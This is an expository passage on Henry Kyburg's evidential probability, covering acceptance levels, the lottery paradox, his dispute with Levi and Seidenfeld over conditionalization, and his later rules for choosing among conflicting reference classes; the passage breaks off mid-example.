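Evidence isn't certain either. A measurement of a length, for example, gives the true length only to within some error. Kyburg admits such a statement as evidence if statements of that kind are seldom wrong, and he requires a higher level of probability for evidence than for practical certainties. If the practical level is p, he suggests √p for the evidence, so a practical level of 0.99 goes with an evidential level of about 0.995. He wants any two pieces of evidence together to be at least practically certain,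 and two independent statements with probability √p have a joint probability of p. Kyburg says this argument suggests the square root but doesn't strictly require it. If the two statements are never both wrong, their joint probability is only 2√p − 1, slightly less than p.

If someone doubts the evidence, Kyburg changes the context. He treats the doubtful statements as the practical certainties in question and judges them relative to statements that are less open to doubt.

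The levels also limit which probabilities we can use. Suppose we are only 99% sure that a coin lands heads between 48% and 52% of the time. If it does, the chance of twelve heads in twelve tosses is at most 0.52¹², or about 1 in 2,600. Kyburg thinks we should still not bet at a thousand to one against twelve heads, because the statistic behind this figure has a 1% chance of being false.

Kyburg concludes that, relative to practical certainties at the level 0.99, an event with a probability of less than 0.01 will not happen, so its expected loss is zero however bad it would be. But the level has to suit the stakes, so anyone weighing a terrible loss against a small gain should raise it. Kyburg admits that few statements about the world will then still count as practically certain.

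### The lottery paradox

Kyburg published the best-known difficulty for this kind of acceptance in 1961. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. The probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999, so at an acceptance level of 0.999 we may accept that it will lose. We may accept the same about every other ticket. But we also accept that one of the tickets will win, which contradicts those thousand statements taken together. Raising the acceptance level doesn't help, because a large enough lottery produces the same contradiction.

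Kyburg answers that accepting two statements does not commit a person to accepting their conjunction. The probability that tickets 1 and 2 will both lose is 0.998, which is below the acceptance level. Kyburg would answer "no" if asked whether ticket 1 will win, but if asked whether tickets 1 and 2 will both lose, he would say that he doesn't know and give the probability. A statement of the form "S and not S" is never probable enough to accept, so the inconsistency appears only when someone combines the accepted statements.

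Kyburg compares the lottery to measurement. We can be sure of each measurement that it lies within three standard deviations of the true value, and he says we can be "equally sure" that in a thousand or so at least one does not. This is slightly overstated if the errors are independent and normally distributed. Each measurement then lies within the limits with probability 0.9973, while the probability that at least one of a thousand lies outside them is about 0.93. It takes about 2,200 measurements to make the two probabilities equal. His point still holds, because nobody would throw out all the measurements for this reason, and there may be no way to tell which one is wrong.

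Kyburg holds that a deductive argument commits us to its conclusion only if we accept the conjunction of its premises. This is his reply to the objection that people reason from several premises at once, as when an engineer who accepts the strength of each beam in a bridge concludes that all the beams are strong enough. He also shows that if each of k statements has a probability of at least 1 − ε, their conjunction has a probability of at least 1 − kε. With 20 beams and a level of 0.99 for each, the probability that all are strong enough is at least 0.80. Independence would raise this bound only to 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. Kyburg considers this an advantage, because a conclusion from many uncertain premises ought to be less secure than a conclusion from one. He seems right, but people then have to keep track of how many uncertain premises they have used, which acceptance was supposed to spare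 them.

Inconsistent knowledge also makes it harder to define probability. In ordinary logic, inconsistent premises entail everything, including every possible statistic about a class. In his 1974 book, Kyburg therefore used the largest consistent subsets of a body of knowledge to help define randomness. He didn't propose that anyone believe these subsets. In the lottery, each would describe one complete outcome, such as a win for ticket 412, and every such outcome is improbable.

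Other philosophers prefer to keep conjunction and restrict acceptance. Keith Lehrer would accept a statement only if it is more probable than every statement that competes with it, so in a fair lottery he accepts nothing about individual tickets. Kyburg answers with a lottery in which the tickets have slightly different chances. We can accept that the least likely ticket will lose, then that the next one will, and so on until we accept that the last remaining ticket will win, although its chance may be tiny. John Pollock attributes the paradox to dependence between the tickets, since one ticket's losing makes the others more likely to win. But Kyburg cites Scott Goodwin and Eric Neufeld, who found that many state and provincial lotteries produce the paradox with independent tickets. One could also accept probable statements one at a time as long as they remain consistent, but then the result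 depends on the order, and ticket 1 is expected to lose if it is considered first but to win if it is considered last.

Many Bayesians would rather give up acceptance and say only that each lottery ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. Kyburg grants that this is possible in principle, but objects that scientists and engineers do not work that way, and that even a probability of one half for heads depends on accepting that about half of all tosses land heads. The Bayesian answer is most attractive for the lottery, where everyone knows the exact chances and gains nothing by rounding them up to certainty. It is less attractive for the coin, because nobody knows its exact frequency of heads and a Bayesian has to supply a prior.

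### Predicting the next toss

Suppose the only evidence about a coin is that it landed heads 4,600 times in 10,000 tosses. On Kyburg's theory, these data by themselves leave the probability of heads on the next toss at [0,1].

If a coin lands heads in 4,600 of 10,000 tosses, that frequency does not apply directly to the next toss, because the next toss is not one of the 10,000. We could consider all sequences of 10,001 tosses of this coin that begin with 4,600 heads in the first 10,000, and ask what share of them end in heads. If the tosses are independent, that share is the coin's long-run frequency of heads, which we don't know. Given the sample, this frequency probably lies in [0.450, 0.470], but a statistic that is only probable is not yet part of the body of evidence.

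In Kyburg's theory, the data change the probability of heads on the next toss only by leading us to accept a general hypothesis. Once we accept as a practical certainty that between 45% and 47% of tosses land heads, the next toss is a random member of the class of tosses, and the probability of heads is [0.450, 0.470] relative to the practical certainties. Relative to the evidence alone, it is still [0, 1]. The two probabilities are consistent because they are relative to different bodies of knowledge.

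Inference from past cases to the next one therefore always goes through a generalization, so the 5% risk of having accepted a false interval disappears from the result. Keeping that risk in the calculation would give a lower bound of 0.95 × 0.450 and an upper bound of 0.95 × 0.470 + 0.05, or roughly [0.43, 0.50]. Kyburg would say that the stakes justify ignoring the difference. Levi and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld have pointed out that probabilities reached this way also need not agree with conditionalization.

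### Inertia

Acceptance later turned out to have an advantage over *imprecise Bayesianism*, a rival theory that also uses intervals. This theory represents a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions and conditionalizes each of them on new evidence. The interval for a statement runs from the lowest to the highest probability it has under the functions in the set. Because someone who knows nothing about a coin can start with a very large set, the theory appeals to *evidentialists*, who hold that evidence alone should determine belief. But someone who starts with such a large set may never learn anything, a problem known as *inertia*.

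A common family of priors for a coin shows how this happens. With a Beta(a, b) prior, a person reasons as if they had already seen a heads and b tails, where a and b can be any positive numbers. After h heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

(a + h)/(a + b + n).

In the set of all such priors, the probability of heads before any tosses is a/(a + b), which can have any value between 0 and 1. After 4,600 heads in 10,000 tosses, it is (a + 4,600)/(a + b + 10,000). With a = 49,400 and b = 600, this is 54,000/60,000, or 0.9. Any other value t between 0 and 1 is also possible. If M is large enough that tM exceeds 4,600 and (1 − t)M exceeds 5,400, then the prior with a = tM − 4,600 and b = (1 − t)M − 5,400 gives heads a probability of tM/M = t. The range is therefore still (0,1) after 10,000 tosses.

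Each of these priors would eventually give a probability close to 0.46 if the coin kept landing heads at that rate. But as Kyburg pointed out in reply to de Finetti's theorem, some priors are strong enough to outweigh any given number of tosses, and this set contains all of them. William Peden, in *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability*, credits this result about Beta priors to Aron Vallinder. Peden also describes a simpler case where the set includes functions that give heads on the next toss a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Conditionalization can't change such a probability, so the interval remains [0,1] unless the evidence establishes the outcome of the toss with certainty.

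Kyburg's agent also begins at [0,1], but after the 10,000 tosses it accepts [0.450, 0.470] for tosses of this coin. The class that contains only the next toss still gives [0,1]. Because [0,1] does not conflict with any other interval, the agent uses the stronger interval, [0.450, 0.470], as with the Mets' home games.

Peden argues that this is how an evidentialist should learn. He imagines someone about to draw from a Tarot deck of unknown composition, for whom the probability of drawing a Fool is [0, 1]. A reliable friend then reports that 90% of the cards are Fools, and the probability becomes [0.9, 0.9]. An imprecise Bayesian could reach the same figure by assuming the selection is random, but an evidentialist has no evidence for that assumption. Kyburg's agent assumes nothing about the selection and uses the deck's composition until better information is available. Peden adds that Kyburg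 devised his rules for reasons other than avoiding inertia.

Imprecise Bayesians can avoid inertia by starting with a smaller set of priors. Suppose they allow only priors for which a + b is at most 2. After the 10,000 tosses, the probability of heads lies between 4,600/10,002 and 4,602/10,002, which is 0.460 to three decimal places. If they allow a + b to go up to 10,000, the range is about 0.23 to 0.73. Susanna Rinard has argued more generally against using [0,1] to represent beliefs. Peden replies that an evidentialist can't restrict the set this way, because no evidence determines how much smaller it should be.

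A critic can say the same about the acceptance level. At 0.95 the agent's interval is [0.450, 0.470], at 0.99 it is [0.447, 0.473], and at 1 the agent accepts nothing uncertain and stays at [0,1]. The coin doesn't determine which level is right. Peden leaves open whether the level should depend on context or be fixed, and he grants that evidentialism loses much of its purpose if people can choose subjectively what counts as evidence. He also says that a full defense of Kyburg would have to justify non-deductive inference, which he does not attempt.

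Choosing a level has some advantages over choosing a set of priors. The level corresponds to a rate of error that anyone can understand, and Kyburg offers a way to set it, by looking at the stakes. But setting it this way is awkward for an evidentialist, because two people who have watched the same 10,000 tosses may accept different intervals for the same coin only because one has a dollar at risk and the other has a house.

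## The dispute with Levi and Seidenfeld over conditionalization, 1977 to 1990

Kyburg's rules assign an interval to a statement relative to one body of knowledge at a time. Bayesians also hold that the probabilities for different bodies of knowledge should be related by conditionalization. In his 1977 paper *Direct Inference*, Isaac Levi showed that Kyburg's rules can violate this requirement even where all the probabilities concerned are single numbers. Levi and Kyburg had studied under the same thesis adviser at Columbia University and remained friends. Both thought that probabilities are often indeterminate, but they disagreed about how much of the Bayesian theory to keep after giving up the demand for a single number for every statement.

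### Petersen the Swede

Seidenfeld retells the example in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*, using Levi's original figures, which are purely illustrative. We know that 90% of Swedes are Protestants and that Petersen is a Swede who lives in Malmö. The share of Protestants among Swedes in Malmö is 85%, 91% or 95%, but we don't know which.

Kyburg represents what we know about the proportion of Protestants in Malmö by the interval [0.85, 0.95]. This interval contains 0.9, the proportion for all Swedes, so the two classes do not conflict, and the more precise figure gives Petersen a probability of 0.9 of being a Protestant. If we then learn that the Malmö rate is 85%, the classes conflict, and the probability becomes 0.85 because Malmö is the narrower class. If we learn instead that the rate is 91%, the probability becomes 0.91, and if we learn that it is 95%, the probability becomes 0.95.

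Each of these answers looks sensible by itself. But suppose we have ruled out 91%, so that the rate is either 85% or 95%. The interval is still [0.85, 0.95], and Kyburg's answer is still 0.9. Let w be the probability that the rate is 85%. Conditionalization requires that

0.85w + 0.95(1 − w) = 0.9,

which gives w = 1/2. If we have ruled out 95% instead, the equation is 0.85w + 0.91(1 − w) = 0.9, and w is 1/6. Nothing we know about Malmö supports either result. The two results also can't both hold if all three rates are still possible, as the last row of the table shows.

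| Possible Malmö rates | Kyburg's probability | What conditionalization requires |
|---|---|---|
| 85% or 95% | 0.9 | the two rates are equally probable |
| 85% or 91% | 0.9 | 91% is five times as probable as 85% |
| 85%, 91% or 95% | 0.9 | by the rows above, weights of 1/7, 5/7 and 1/7, which give 0.907 |

Seidenfeld points out that no Bayesian model agrees with all six of Kyburg's probabilities, three for the single rates and three for these combinations. The gap between 0.907 and 0.9 is small, but it's still a contradiction. A classical function that stays inside Kyburg's intervals for one body of knowledge therefore can't always do so for several.

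Kyburg would not accept the weights in the table. He has no statistics on how often a city has one rate or another, so for him the probability that the Malmö rate is 85% is [0, 1]. The weights follow only if one adds conditionalization to his rules, and he took the example as a reason not to add it.

### Confirmational conditionalization

In *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View*, Levi says that a person's probabilities depend on their body of knowledge and on a *confirmational commitment*, a standing rule that assigns probabilities relative to every body of knowledge they might have. *Confirmational conditionalization* requires the probabilities this rule assigns relative to K together with T to be the ones it assigns relative to K, conditionalized on T. This constraint applies to the rule, so Levi's objection does not depend on how people change their minds over time.

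The usual Bayesian rule for learning follows from the confirmational version only if people keep the same commitment while they learn. Levi thinks that they sometimes have good reason to change it, and a person who does so may depart from conditionalization over time without violating the confirmational version. Kyburg can't explain a departure this way, because his rules are supposed to be the same for everyone at every time. If his probabilities before and after learning T aren't related by conditionalization, the rules themselves are responsible, whether or not this is a fault.

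Levi advises always using the narrowest reference class to which the case is known to belong, however vague its statistics. In Petersen's case that class is residents of Malmö, and someone with no opinion about which rate is correct has the probability interval [0.85, 0.95].

He supports this advice with a case that seems to me more damaging to Kyburg than the Petersen case. A fair coin decides which of two urns Jones's ball will come from. Urn A, used for heads, holds 90 red balls and 10 blue ones. Urn B, used for tails, holds one white ball and either 90 red and 9 blue or 80 red and 19 blue. Jones knows that the coin landed tails.

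The share of red in urn B lies in [0.8, 0.9]. In the wider class of all trials, half the balls come from urn A, and the share of red lies in [0.85, 0.9]. The second interval lies inside the first, so Kyburg's rules select it. But it is narrower only because of urn A, and Jones knows that his ball did not come from that urn. The share of white is 0.01 in urn B and 0.005 among all trials. These figures conflict, so for white the rules select urn B. Jones therefore uses his knowledge of the toss when judging whether the ball is white, but not when judging whether it is red.

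Kyburg, in turn, objected to Levi's reliance on *chances*. Levi's direct inferences start from chances, which belong to kinds of trial such as tossing a coin by a certain method, whereas Kyburg's start from frequencies in classes, such as the share of Protestants among Swedes. In *Levi, Petersen, and Direct Inference*, Kyburg grants that if someone draws Petersen at random from the Swedes, the chance that he is a Protestant is 0.9, but argues that this way of getting chances from frequencies, applied generally, leads to mostly trivial results. Few of the people we have to make judgments about were picked by a random draw, so a theory that relies on frequencies can be applied in more cases. This is a reason to doubt Levi's alternative, but it does not remove the contradiction in the table.

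### Called-off bets and conditional bets

To state the dispute in terms of bets, let S be "Petersen is a Protestant" and T be "the Malmö rate is 95%," and suppose the only other possible rate is 85%. A *called-off bet* on S given T is a bet made now and canceled, with stakes returned, if T is false. A *conditional bet* is one made later, after the bettor has accepted T. Ramsey showed that a person can avoid a sure loss only if their price for a called-off bet that pays a dollar equals the probability of "S and T" divided by the probability of T. His argument concerns only bets that a person is willing to make at one time.

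Under Kyburg's rules, a conditional bet on S costs 95 cents if we have accepted the higher rate and 85 cents if we have accepted the lower one. It's natural to use the same prices for the called-off bets. Suppose someone does so, and also prices a dollar ticket on S at 90 cents and a dollar ticket on the 85% rate at 30 cents. Kyburg's interval for that rate is [0, 1], which permits any price.

An opponent can now make this person lose 2 cents for certain. The opponent buys the ticket on S for 90 cents and sells the person both called-off bets. One of these will be canceled, and the other will pay the same as the ticket. So far, the person gains 5 cents if the Malmö rate is 85% and loses 5 if it is 95%. The opponent then buys from the person, for 3 cents, a ticket that pays 10 cents if the rate is 85%, which leaves the person with a loss of 2 cents in either case.

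The person could avoid this by pricing a ticket on the 85% rate at 50 cents, but that means accepting the weight of 1/2, which nothing supports. The other remedy is to price called-off bets differently from conditional bets. If the ticket on the 85% rate stays at 30 cents and the called-off bet given that rate stays at 85 cents, the called-off bet given the 95% rate has to cost about 92 cents. Once the person accepts that the rate is 95%, the same bet on Petersen costs 95 cents.

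Levi argues from the *sure-thing principle* that the two prices should be equal. According to this principle, if all the options open to a person pay the same in some possible state of the world, the size of that payoff should not affect which option the person prefers. A called-off bet has this structure, because if T is false the person gets the stake back and is no better or worse off than without the bet. Levi adds that the preference should stay the same if the person stops regarding that state as possible. With this addition, accepting T can't change the price of the bet.

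Kyburg has to reject the addition, and his theory gives him a reason to. While both rates are possible, the Malmö figures are vague and the national figure is the better guide. Accepting T makes the Malmö figures exact, so they displace the national one. The possibility that T is false therefore affects which statistics a person should use, as well as what the bet pays. Still, few people would be comfortable pricing a bet on Petersen at 92 cents if the bet counts only when 95% of Malmö's Swedes are Protestants. Levi writes that anyone who finds this reasoning compelling, as he does, must reject Kyburg's view of direct inference, but he doesn't claim to have proved his case.

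### Something for nothing

In another of Levi's examples, Smith is blindfolded and draws a ball from one of two urns, C and D. He knows nothing about how the urn was chosen. Urn C holds 90 black balls and 10 white ones, and urn D holds 10 black and 90 white. The ball wins if it is black and from C, or white and from D. In each urn 90% of the balls win, so the probability of a win is 0.9. Smith then sees that the ball is black.

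The ball now wins if and only if it came from urn C. Among draws that produce a black ball, the share from C could be anything, since it depends on how often people use that urn. The interval for this class is therefore [0, 1], which does not conflict with 0.9. On Kyburg's rules the probability of a win stays at 0.9, so by the equivalence condition the probability that the ball came from C is also 0.9. Before Smith saw the color, the probability that it came from C was [0, 1].

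A Bayesian can't get this result without a prior. If the probability of urn C was p, a black ball changes it to

0.9p/(0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)).

This equals 0.9 only if p is 1/2. If p is 0.01, the new value is about 0.08. The set of all possible priors gives a range from 0 to 1, just as before the draw. Levi accuses Kyburg of creating knowledge from nothing and says that "there is no free lunch." The example has the same structure as Fisher's fiducial argument, in which winning corresponds to a measurement falling within 1 of the true mean. Levi made the same complaint about Fisher.

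Levi's position also has a drawback here. Someone who conditionalizes the set of all priors gives a win probability 0.9 before seeing the ball. If the ball is black, the range widens to [0, 1], and the same happens if it is white. This is an example of *dilation*. Before looking, Smith would have good reason to pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar on a win. The ball must be black or white, and seeing either color removes that reason.

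Kyburg's rules avoid dilation by keeping the reference class with the precise statistics. Seidenfeld, whose thesis Levi had supervised, describes Levi's analysis as establishing that, in general, choosing reference classes to avoid dilation is inconsistent with conditionalizing sets of probabilities. His earlier essay *Forbidden Fruit* (2007) also discussed how this inconsistency affects ordinary statistical problems. Levi charges that Kyburg gets something for nothing, but under Levi's own approach, learning a fact that seems harmless can make a precise probability imprecise.

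### The betting argument over time

The loss Ramsey described involves bets made at a single time. Showing that people should also change their probabilities by conditionalization requires bets made at different times. Paul Teller published such an argument in 1973 and credited it to David Lewis, who credited Hilary Putnam.

Suppose, for example, that before the draw Smith gives urn C probability 3/4, which Kyburg's intervals allow. The probability of a black ball is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and the probability of a black ball from C is 0.675. Conditionalization would raise the probability of C after a black ball to 0.675/0.70, or about 0.964. But Smith follows Kyburg and will raise it only to 0.9. An opponent who knows this sells Smith three tickets before the draw.

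| Ticket | Price | If the ball is white | If the ball is black |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 if the ball is black and from C | $67.50 | $0 | sold back for $90.00 |
| $96.43 if the ball is white | $28.93 | $96.43 | $0 |
| $6.43 if the ball is black | $4.50 | $0 | $6.43 |
| Total | $100.93 | $96.43 | $96.43 |

Smith regards each price as fair when it is paid, and loses $4.50 whatever happens.

Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos (1989) answer this argument in *Against Conditionalization*, which *Synthese* published the following year. They repeat Kyburg's point that avoiding a sure loss takes only deductive logic. They also point out that the argument assumes that people have exact degrees of belief, set their odds by them and accept every bet at those odds, and that somebody is trying to exploit them. They compare this last assumption to paranoia. They add that a bet ties up money until someone settles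 it, so even a coldly rational person will want a return on that money and will pay less than a dollar in total for a ticket on S and a ticket on "not S."

The argument over time also assumes that Smith can list in advance everything Smith might learn, that the opponent knows in which direction Smith's odds will depart from conditionalization, and that Smith will agree to sell the first ticket back. Bacchus and his coauthors point out that nobody is forced to sell it back. If Smith keeps the ticket and the ball did come from C, Smith ends up $5.50 ahead.

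That last point is weak, because after seeing a black ball, Smith regards $90 as a fair price for the ticket. An opponent can also predict Smith's new odds, because anyone can look up Kyburg's rules. The best reply is that Smith need not name a price for urn C before the draw. Kyburg's interval for it is [0, 1], and a person with that interval can decline to treat $67.50 as a fair price for the first ticket. The betting argument is therefore much stronger against someone who has exact degrees of belief and departs from conditionalization than against someone who starts from wide intervals.

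### Counterexamples to conditionalization

Teller also gave an argument that does not involve bets. If two statements each entail E and are equally probable, they should remain equally probable after a person learns E and nothing else relevant. Given some further assumptions, this principle is equivalent to conditionalization.

Bacchus and colleagues try to refute the principle with a variant of Levi's Petersen example. A person knows that Peterson is Scandinavian and assumes that all Scandinavians are either Swedes or Norwegians. The person assigns probability 0.2 to the statement that 80% of Scandinavians are Swedes, made up of 0.1 that the statement is true and Peterson is a Swede, and 0.1 that it is true and he is a Norwegian. When the person learns that the statement is true, conditionalization gives a probability of 0.1/0.2, or one half, that Peterson is a Swede. Bacchus and colleagues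 think the person may reasonably lean toward "Swede" because of the new statistic.

A Bayesian will reply that the original 0.2 should not have been divided equally. The authors answer that the person may have had other evidence about Peterson. But if that evidence was strong enough to offset the statistic beforehand, it should also count against relying on the statistic afterward. The example shows a tension between direct inference and certain priors, but not that conditionalization is at fault.

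Their other example uses Teller's own case of a race between two men. A spectator thinks that the runners are equally likely to win and fully expects a tie. One runner is overconfident, and the other needs the prize to save his daughter's life, but the spectator's evidence about psychological factors is mixed, so the spectator disregards them. The spectator then learns that somebody won, but not who, concludes that it was a mistake to disregard the runners' motives, and now favors the desperate one. Bacchus and his coauthors find this reasonable. In their view, the spectator has learned only that somebody won, but now judges the old evidence differently.

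This is a plausible criticism of the rule that people must always conditionalize over time. But Levi can accept the criticism, since he would say that the spectator has changed commitments. He objects to Kyburg's use of a fixed rule that violates confirmational conditionalization, and the criticism does not support such a rule.

A case from Carnap comes closer to what Kyburg needs. Carnap suggested that the parameter λ, which controls how slowly evidence takes effect, might be set to the square root of the number of observations. Suppose that two of four observed objects have a certain property, whose starting probability (1/k in Carnap's formula) is 1/4. With λ = √4 = 2, the probability that the fifth object has the property is 2.5/6, or about 0.417, and the probability that the sixth has it if the fifth does is 3.5/7 = 0.5. But once the fifth object turns out to have the property, λ becomes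 √5, and the probability for the sixth is about 0.492. An opponent could exploit the difference in the same way as with Smith.

The authors doubt that anyone would call Carnap irrational for this. The procedure he suggested is fixed in advance, as Kyburg's is, but it does not conditionalize. The example shows that a serious theorist found such a procedure worth considering. A Bayesian can still answer that Carnap should have rejected it because it does not conditionalize, and the authors note that he did not repeat the suggestion in his later work.

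### Where Kyburg and the Bayesians agree

Kyburg accepted conditionalization in some cases. Bacchus and colleagues say that even those who base probability on frequencies accept it when they know the joint distribution of two quantities and then learn the value of one. Kyburg illustrates this with two urns that people choose equally often. The first holds one white and one black ball, and the second holds one white and two black balls. Someone draws a black ball. In repeated trials, a quarter produce a black ball from the first urn and a third produce one from the second, so the first urn accounts for (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/3) = 3/7 of the black balls.

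Conditionalization gives 3/7 as the probability that this ball came from the first urn. Kyburg's rules give the same answer by selecting a reference class. The first urn is used in 1/2 of all trials, but the evidence places this draw in a narrower class, the trials with a black ball, and the first urn is known to be used in 3/7 of those. Because the two shares conflict, Kyburg's rules use the one from the narrower class.

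The agreement can hold even when the statistics are vague. Suppose we know only that each urn is used at least 20% of the time. Among all trials, the share that use the first urn lies in [0.2, 0.8]. Among the trials that yield a black ball, that share lies in about [0.16, 0.75]. Neither interval contains the other, so the narrower class again takes precedence. Conditionalizing the whole set of distributions gives the same interval.

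In general, the two approaches agree when new evidence leads to the subclass of cases where that evidence holds, and the statistics for that subclass are usable. For Smith's black ball they are not usable, because the interval is [0, 1]. If Smith knew that people choose urn C 80% of the time, 0.72/0.74 of the black balls, or about 97%, would come from C. That figure would replace 0.9, and Smith would agree with the Bayesian. Jones's tosses are a harder case for Kyburg, because the subclass has informative statistics but his theory still uses the wider class.

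### The mean and the median

Seidenfeld also objected that Kyburg's rules could conflict with the statistical idea of *sufficiency*. A summary of a sample is sufficient if, once we know it, the rest of the sample adds no information about the unknown quantity. If a scale's errors are normally distributed with a known spread, the mean of repeated weighings is sufficient for the true weight, but the median is not.

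Suppose someone weighs an object 25 times on a scale whose errors have a standard deviation of 5 mg. Across such samples, the mean has a standard deviation of 1 mg and the median has a standard deviation of about 1.25 mg. In this sample, the mean is 1,000 mg and the median is 1,002 mg. We want the probability that the true weight is between 998 and 1,002 mg.

This is true if and only if the mean is within 2 mg of the true weight, which happens in about 95% of samples. It is also true if and only if the median is too high by between 0 and 4 mg, which happens in about 50% of samples. By the equivalence condition, both frequencies are candidates for the probability of the same statement. They conflict, and neither concerns a narrower class, since both describe all samples of 25 weighings. If these were the only statistics, Kyburg's answer would be [0, 1], although any statistician would use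 the mean and say 95%.

Bayesians don't face this problem because, whatever prior they start from, only the mean affects their new probabilities. Kyburg can reach the statistician's answer by considering the mean and median together. In samples of this kind, the gap between the two is independent of the error in the mean. So among samples in which the median is 2 mg higher than the mean, the mean is still within 2 mg of the true weight about 95% of the time. In exactly those cases the median is too high by between 0 and 4 mg, so that also happens about 95% of the time, and the figure of 50% no longer applies.

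To get this result in general, a theory needs a rule for when joint statistics about two quantities take precedence over statistics about each separately. The objection was one reason Kyburg revised his rules in the 1980s.

### What each side has to give up

Both sides agree that if we know the Malmö rate, we should use it for Petersen. The contradiction arises when we also accept both Kyburg's probability of 0.9 for cases where we know the local rate only roughly and Levi's confirmational conditionalization, so we have to reject one of the two. In *The Basic Bayesian Blunder*, Kyburg recommends keeping direct inference where it conflicts with Bayesian principles.

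Kyburg then has to maintain that the odds people offer on called-off bets don't commit them to any odds after they accept the condition. The criticism of the betting argument allows this, since a person with wide intervals can avoid the sure loss. He also has to maintain that vague statistics about a narrow class don't always override precise statistics about a wide class. This is plausible for Petersen but much less so for Jones, who knows that the wide class includes draws from the wrong urn. But Kyburg could restrict the second claim without accepting conditionalization, for instance by making it harder to override statistics about classes that reflect how the case came about.

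Levi has to maintain that accepting T does not change a bet that would have been canceled if T were false. He also has to accept dilation or supply priors that rule it out. He leaves the choice of priors to the context of each inquiry and admits that "appealing to context can be the refuge of the philosophical scoundrel." Without priors that rule out dilation, someone who knows that 90% of Swedes are Protestants may have to stop using that figure for Petersen on learning that he lives in Malmö, even if they know nothing about the rate there.

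## New rules for conflicting reference classes, 1983 to 1991

Under the rules described so far, a reference class can take precedence over a conflicting class only if it is a subset of that class. Kyburg began to rewrite these rules in 1983, and by 1988 he had three principles for settling conflicts, which he called the subset, Bayesian and supersample principles. For conflicts that none of them could settle, he first adopted a construction of Loui's, then replaced it with something simpler.

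### The subset principle

Ball 18 is in urn A, where 80% of the balls are black. The urn is in a room where half the balls are black. The balls in the urn are a subset of the balls in the room, so the 80% figure takes precedence over the 50% figure. This is Reichenbach's preference for narrow classes, or *specificity*. Kyburg had to word the principle more broadly because of his equivalence condition.

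Suppose someone is about to choose a ball from the room, and it will be ball 18. Under ordinary conditions, half of all such choosings yield a black ball. Ball 18 is black if and only if this choosing yields a black ball, so 50% applies again, this time as a statistic about choosings. The simple rule can't remove it, because choosings are events, and a set of balls is not a subset of a set of events.

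Under Kyburg's wording, we remove the statistic about choosings if we know of a narrower class of choosings that includes this one and has the same frequency of black as the urn. Choosings from urn A are such a class if we know that 80% of them yield a black ball. If we don't know this, the conflict remains. Kyburg thinks it should, since people who choose from urn A might tend to pick the white balls.

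In *Beyond Specificity*, Kyburg (1989) gives a stranger example. Tweety is a penguin, so we expect that she can't fly, although most birds can. But the set that contains only Tweety is a subset of the birds, and subsets of birds are typically also subsets of the things that fly, which suggests that she can fly. Penguins are not a subset of the class of *sets* of birds, so the simple form of specificity doesn't apply. The broader principle does, because we can compare sets of penguins with sets of birds. Kyburg admits that the example is baroque, but it matters because the equivalence condition allows endless rewordings of this kind, and a rewording of a bad reference class shouldn't override a good one.

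### The Bayesian principle

Now suppose that the room holds 100 balls, 50 of them black, in ten urns. Nine urns hold four black balls and one white ball each. The tenth holds the other 55 balls, of which 14 are black. Someone picks an urn at random and then picks a ball at random from that urn. If this is ball 18, the frequency of black that matters is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 14/55 ≈ 0.745.

The 50% figure for the room doesn't account for how the person picked the ball. The nine small urns hold only 45% of the balls, but 90% of the picks come from them.

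Specificity doesn't explain why we should use 0.745, because we don't know which urn the ball came from and so can't place it in a narrower class of balls. Kyburg mistakenly adds that no set of balls from the room could have this frequency, but a set of 41 black balls and 14 white ones has exactly this frequency. (The remark was true in his draft, where he divided by 45 balls in the tenth urn instead of 55 and got 0.751.) His argument doesn't depend on the remark, because we don't know that ball 18 belongs to any such set.

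He solves this by building a wider class to which the subset idea can apply. He pairs every urn with every ball in the room, whether or not the ball is in that urn. Half of these 1,000 pairs contain a black ball, the same proportion as in the room. The pair of the chosen urn and ball 18 belongs to this class, but also to the narrower class of pairs in which the ball comes from the urn. The statistic for the narrower class therefore replaces the one for the room.

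Counting each pair of an urn and a ball inside it once gives 100 pairs, half of which contain a black ball. To get 0.745, we have to count picks instead, with each urn turning up equally often. In 550 picks, 55 from each urn, we would expect 44 black balls from each small urn and 14 from the large one. That makes 410 black balls, and 410/550 is 0.745.

Kyburg named the principle "Bayesian" because 0.9 serves here as a prior probability and 0.8 as a conditional one. The principle can reverse what we would expect from the overall frequency. In *Beyond Specificity*, nine cages each hold one sparrow and two penguins, and a tenth holds 171 sparrows and two penguins, so 180 of the 200 birds in the room can fly. But if someone picks a cage and then a bird from it, the bird can fly only about 40% of the time. If we don't know which cage they picked, we should therefore expect that the bird can't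 fly.

The principle gives priority to statistics on how a case came about, which Levi's example of Jones and the two urns seemed to require. But it doesn't change Kyburg's answer to that example, because the principles apply only when intervals conflict, and the two intervals for red don't. Kyburg would still count draws from the wrong urn. His answer about Petersen doesn't change either, for the same reason.

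### The supersample principle

The remaining principle concerns samples. Suppose we observe 10,000 members of a population and find that 5,000 of them have property B. Whatever the population is like, the proportion of B's in at least 97.5% of samples of this size is within 0.04 of the proportion in the population. If we have no better information about this sample, we may conclude that between 46% and 54% of the population are B's.

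But the 5,000 B's we observed are also a sample, and in this sample the share is 100%. In about 97% or more of all samples of 5,000, the share is within 0.04 of the population's. By the same reasoning, we would then conclude that at least 96% of the population are B's.

The statement that the population's share lies between 46% and 54% has a probability of at least 0.975 based on the sample of 10,000, but at most about 0.03 based on the sample of 5,000. Specificity can't settle this conflict because the reference classes here consist of samples, and no sample of 5,000 is also a sample of 10,000. Under the supersample principle, we use the larger sample if it contains the smaller one.

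Without a rule like this, a person could support almost any conclusion by picking the right part of a large sample. If 75% of 10,000 observed birds can fly, for example, a person could pick 5,000 of them that include all 2,500 flightless ones and infer that only about half of all birds fly. The rule also implies that people with separate samples from one population should pool them, since the combined sample contains each of the separate ones.

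Better information can still override the larger sample. If we know that the sample was drawn by a method that seldom produces representative samples, or that the population itself came from a collection whose make-up we know, the subset or Bayesian principle applies instead.

Kyburg believed that these three principles were all we need, because he had seen no example that called for another, although he allowed that others might turn up. He also noted that the subset principle follows from the Bayesian one.

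The principles can combine in surprising ways, because we may use a class only if all its conflicts are resolved in its favor. *An Evidential Probability Shell User's Manual for version 1.00* (Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg 1990) includes a test of a program that applies Kyburg's rules. In the test, an object belongs to three classes, A, B and C, and C is a subclass of A.

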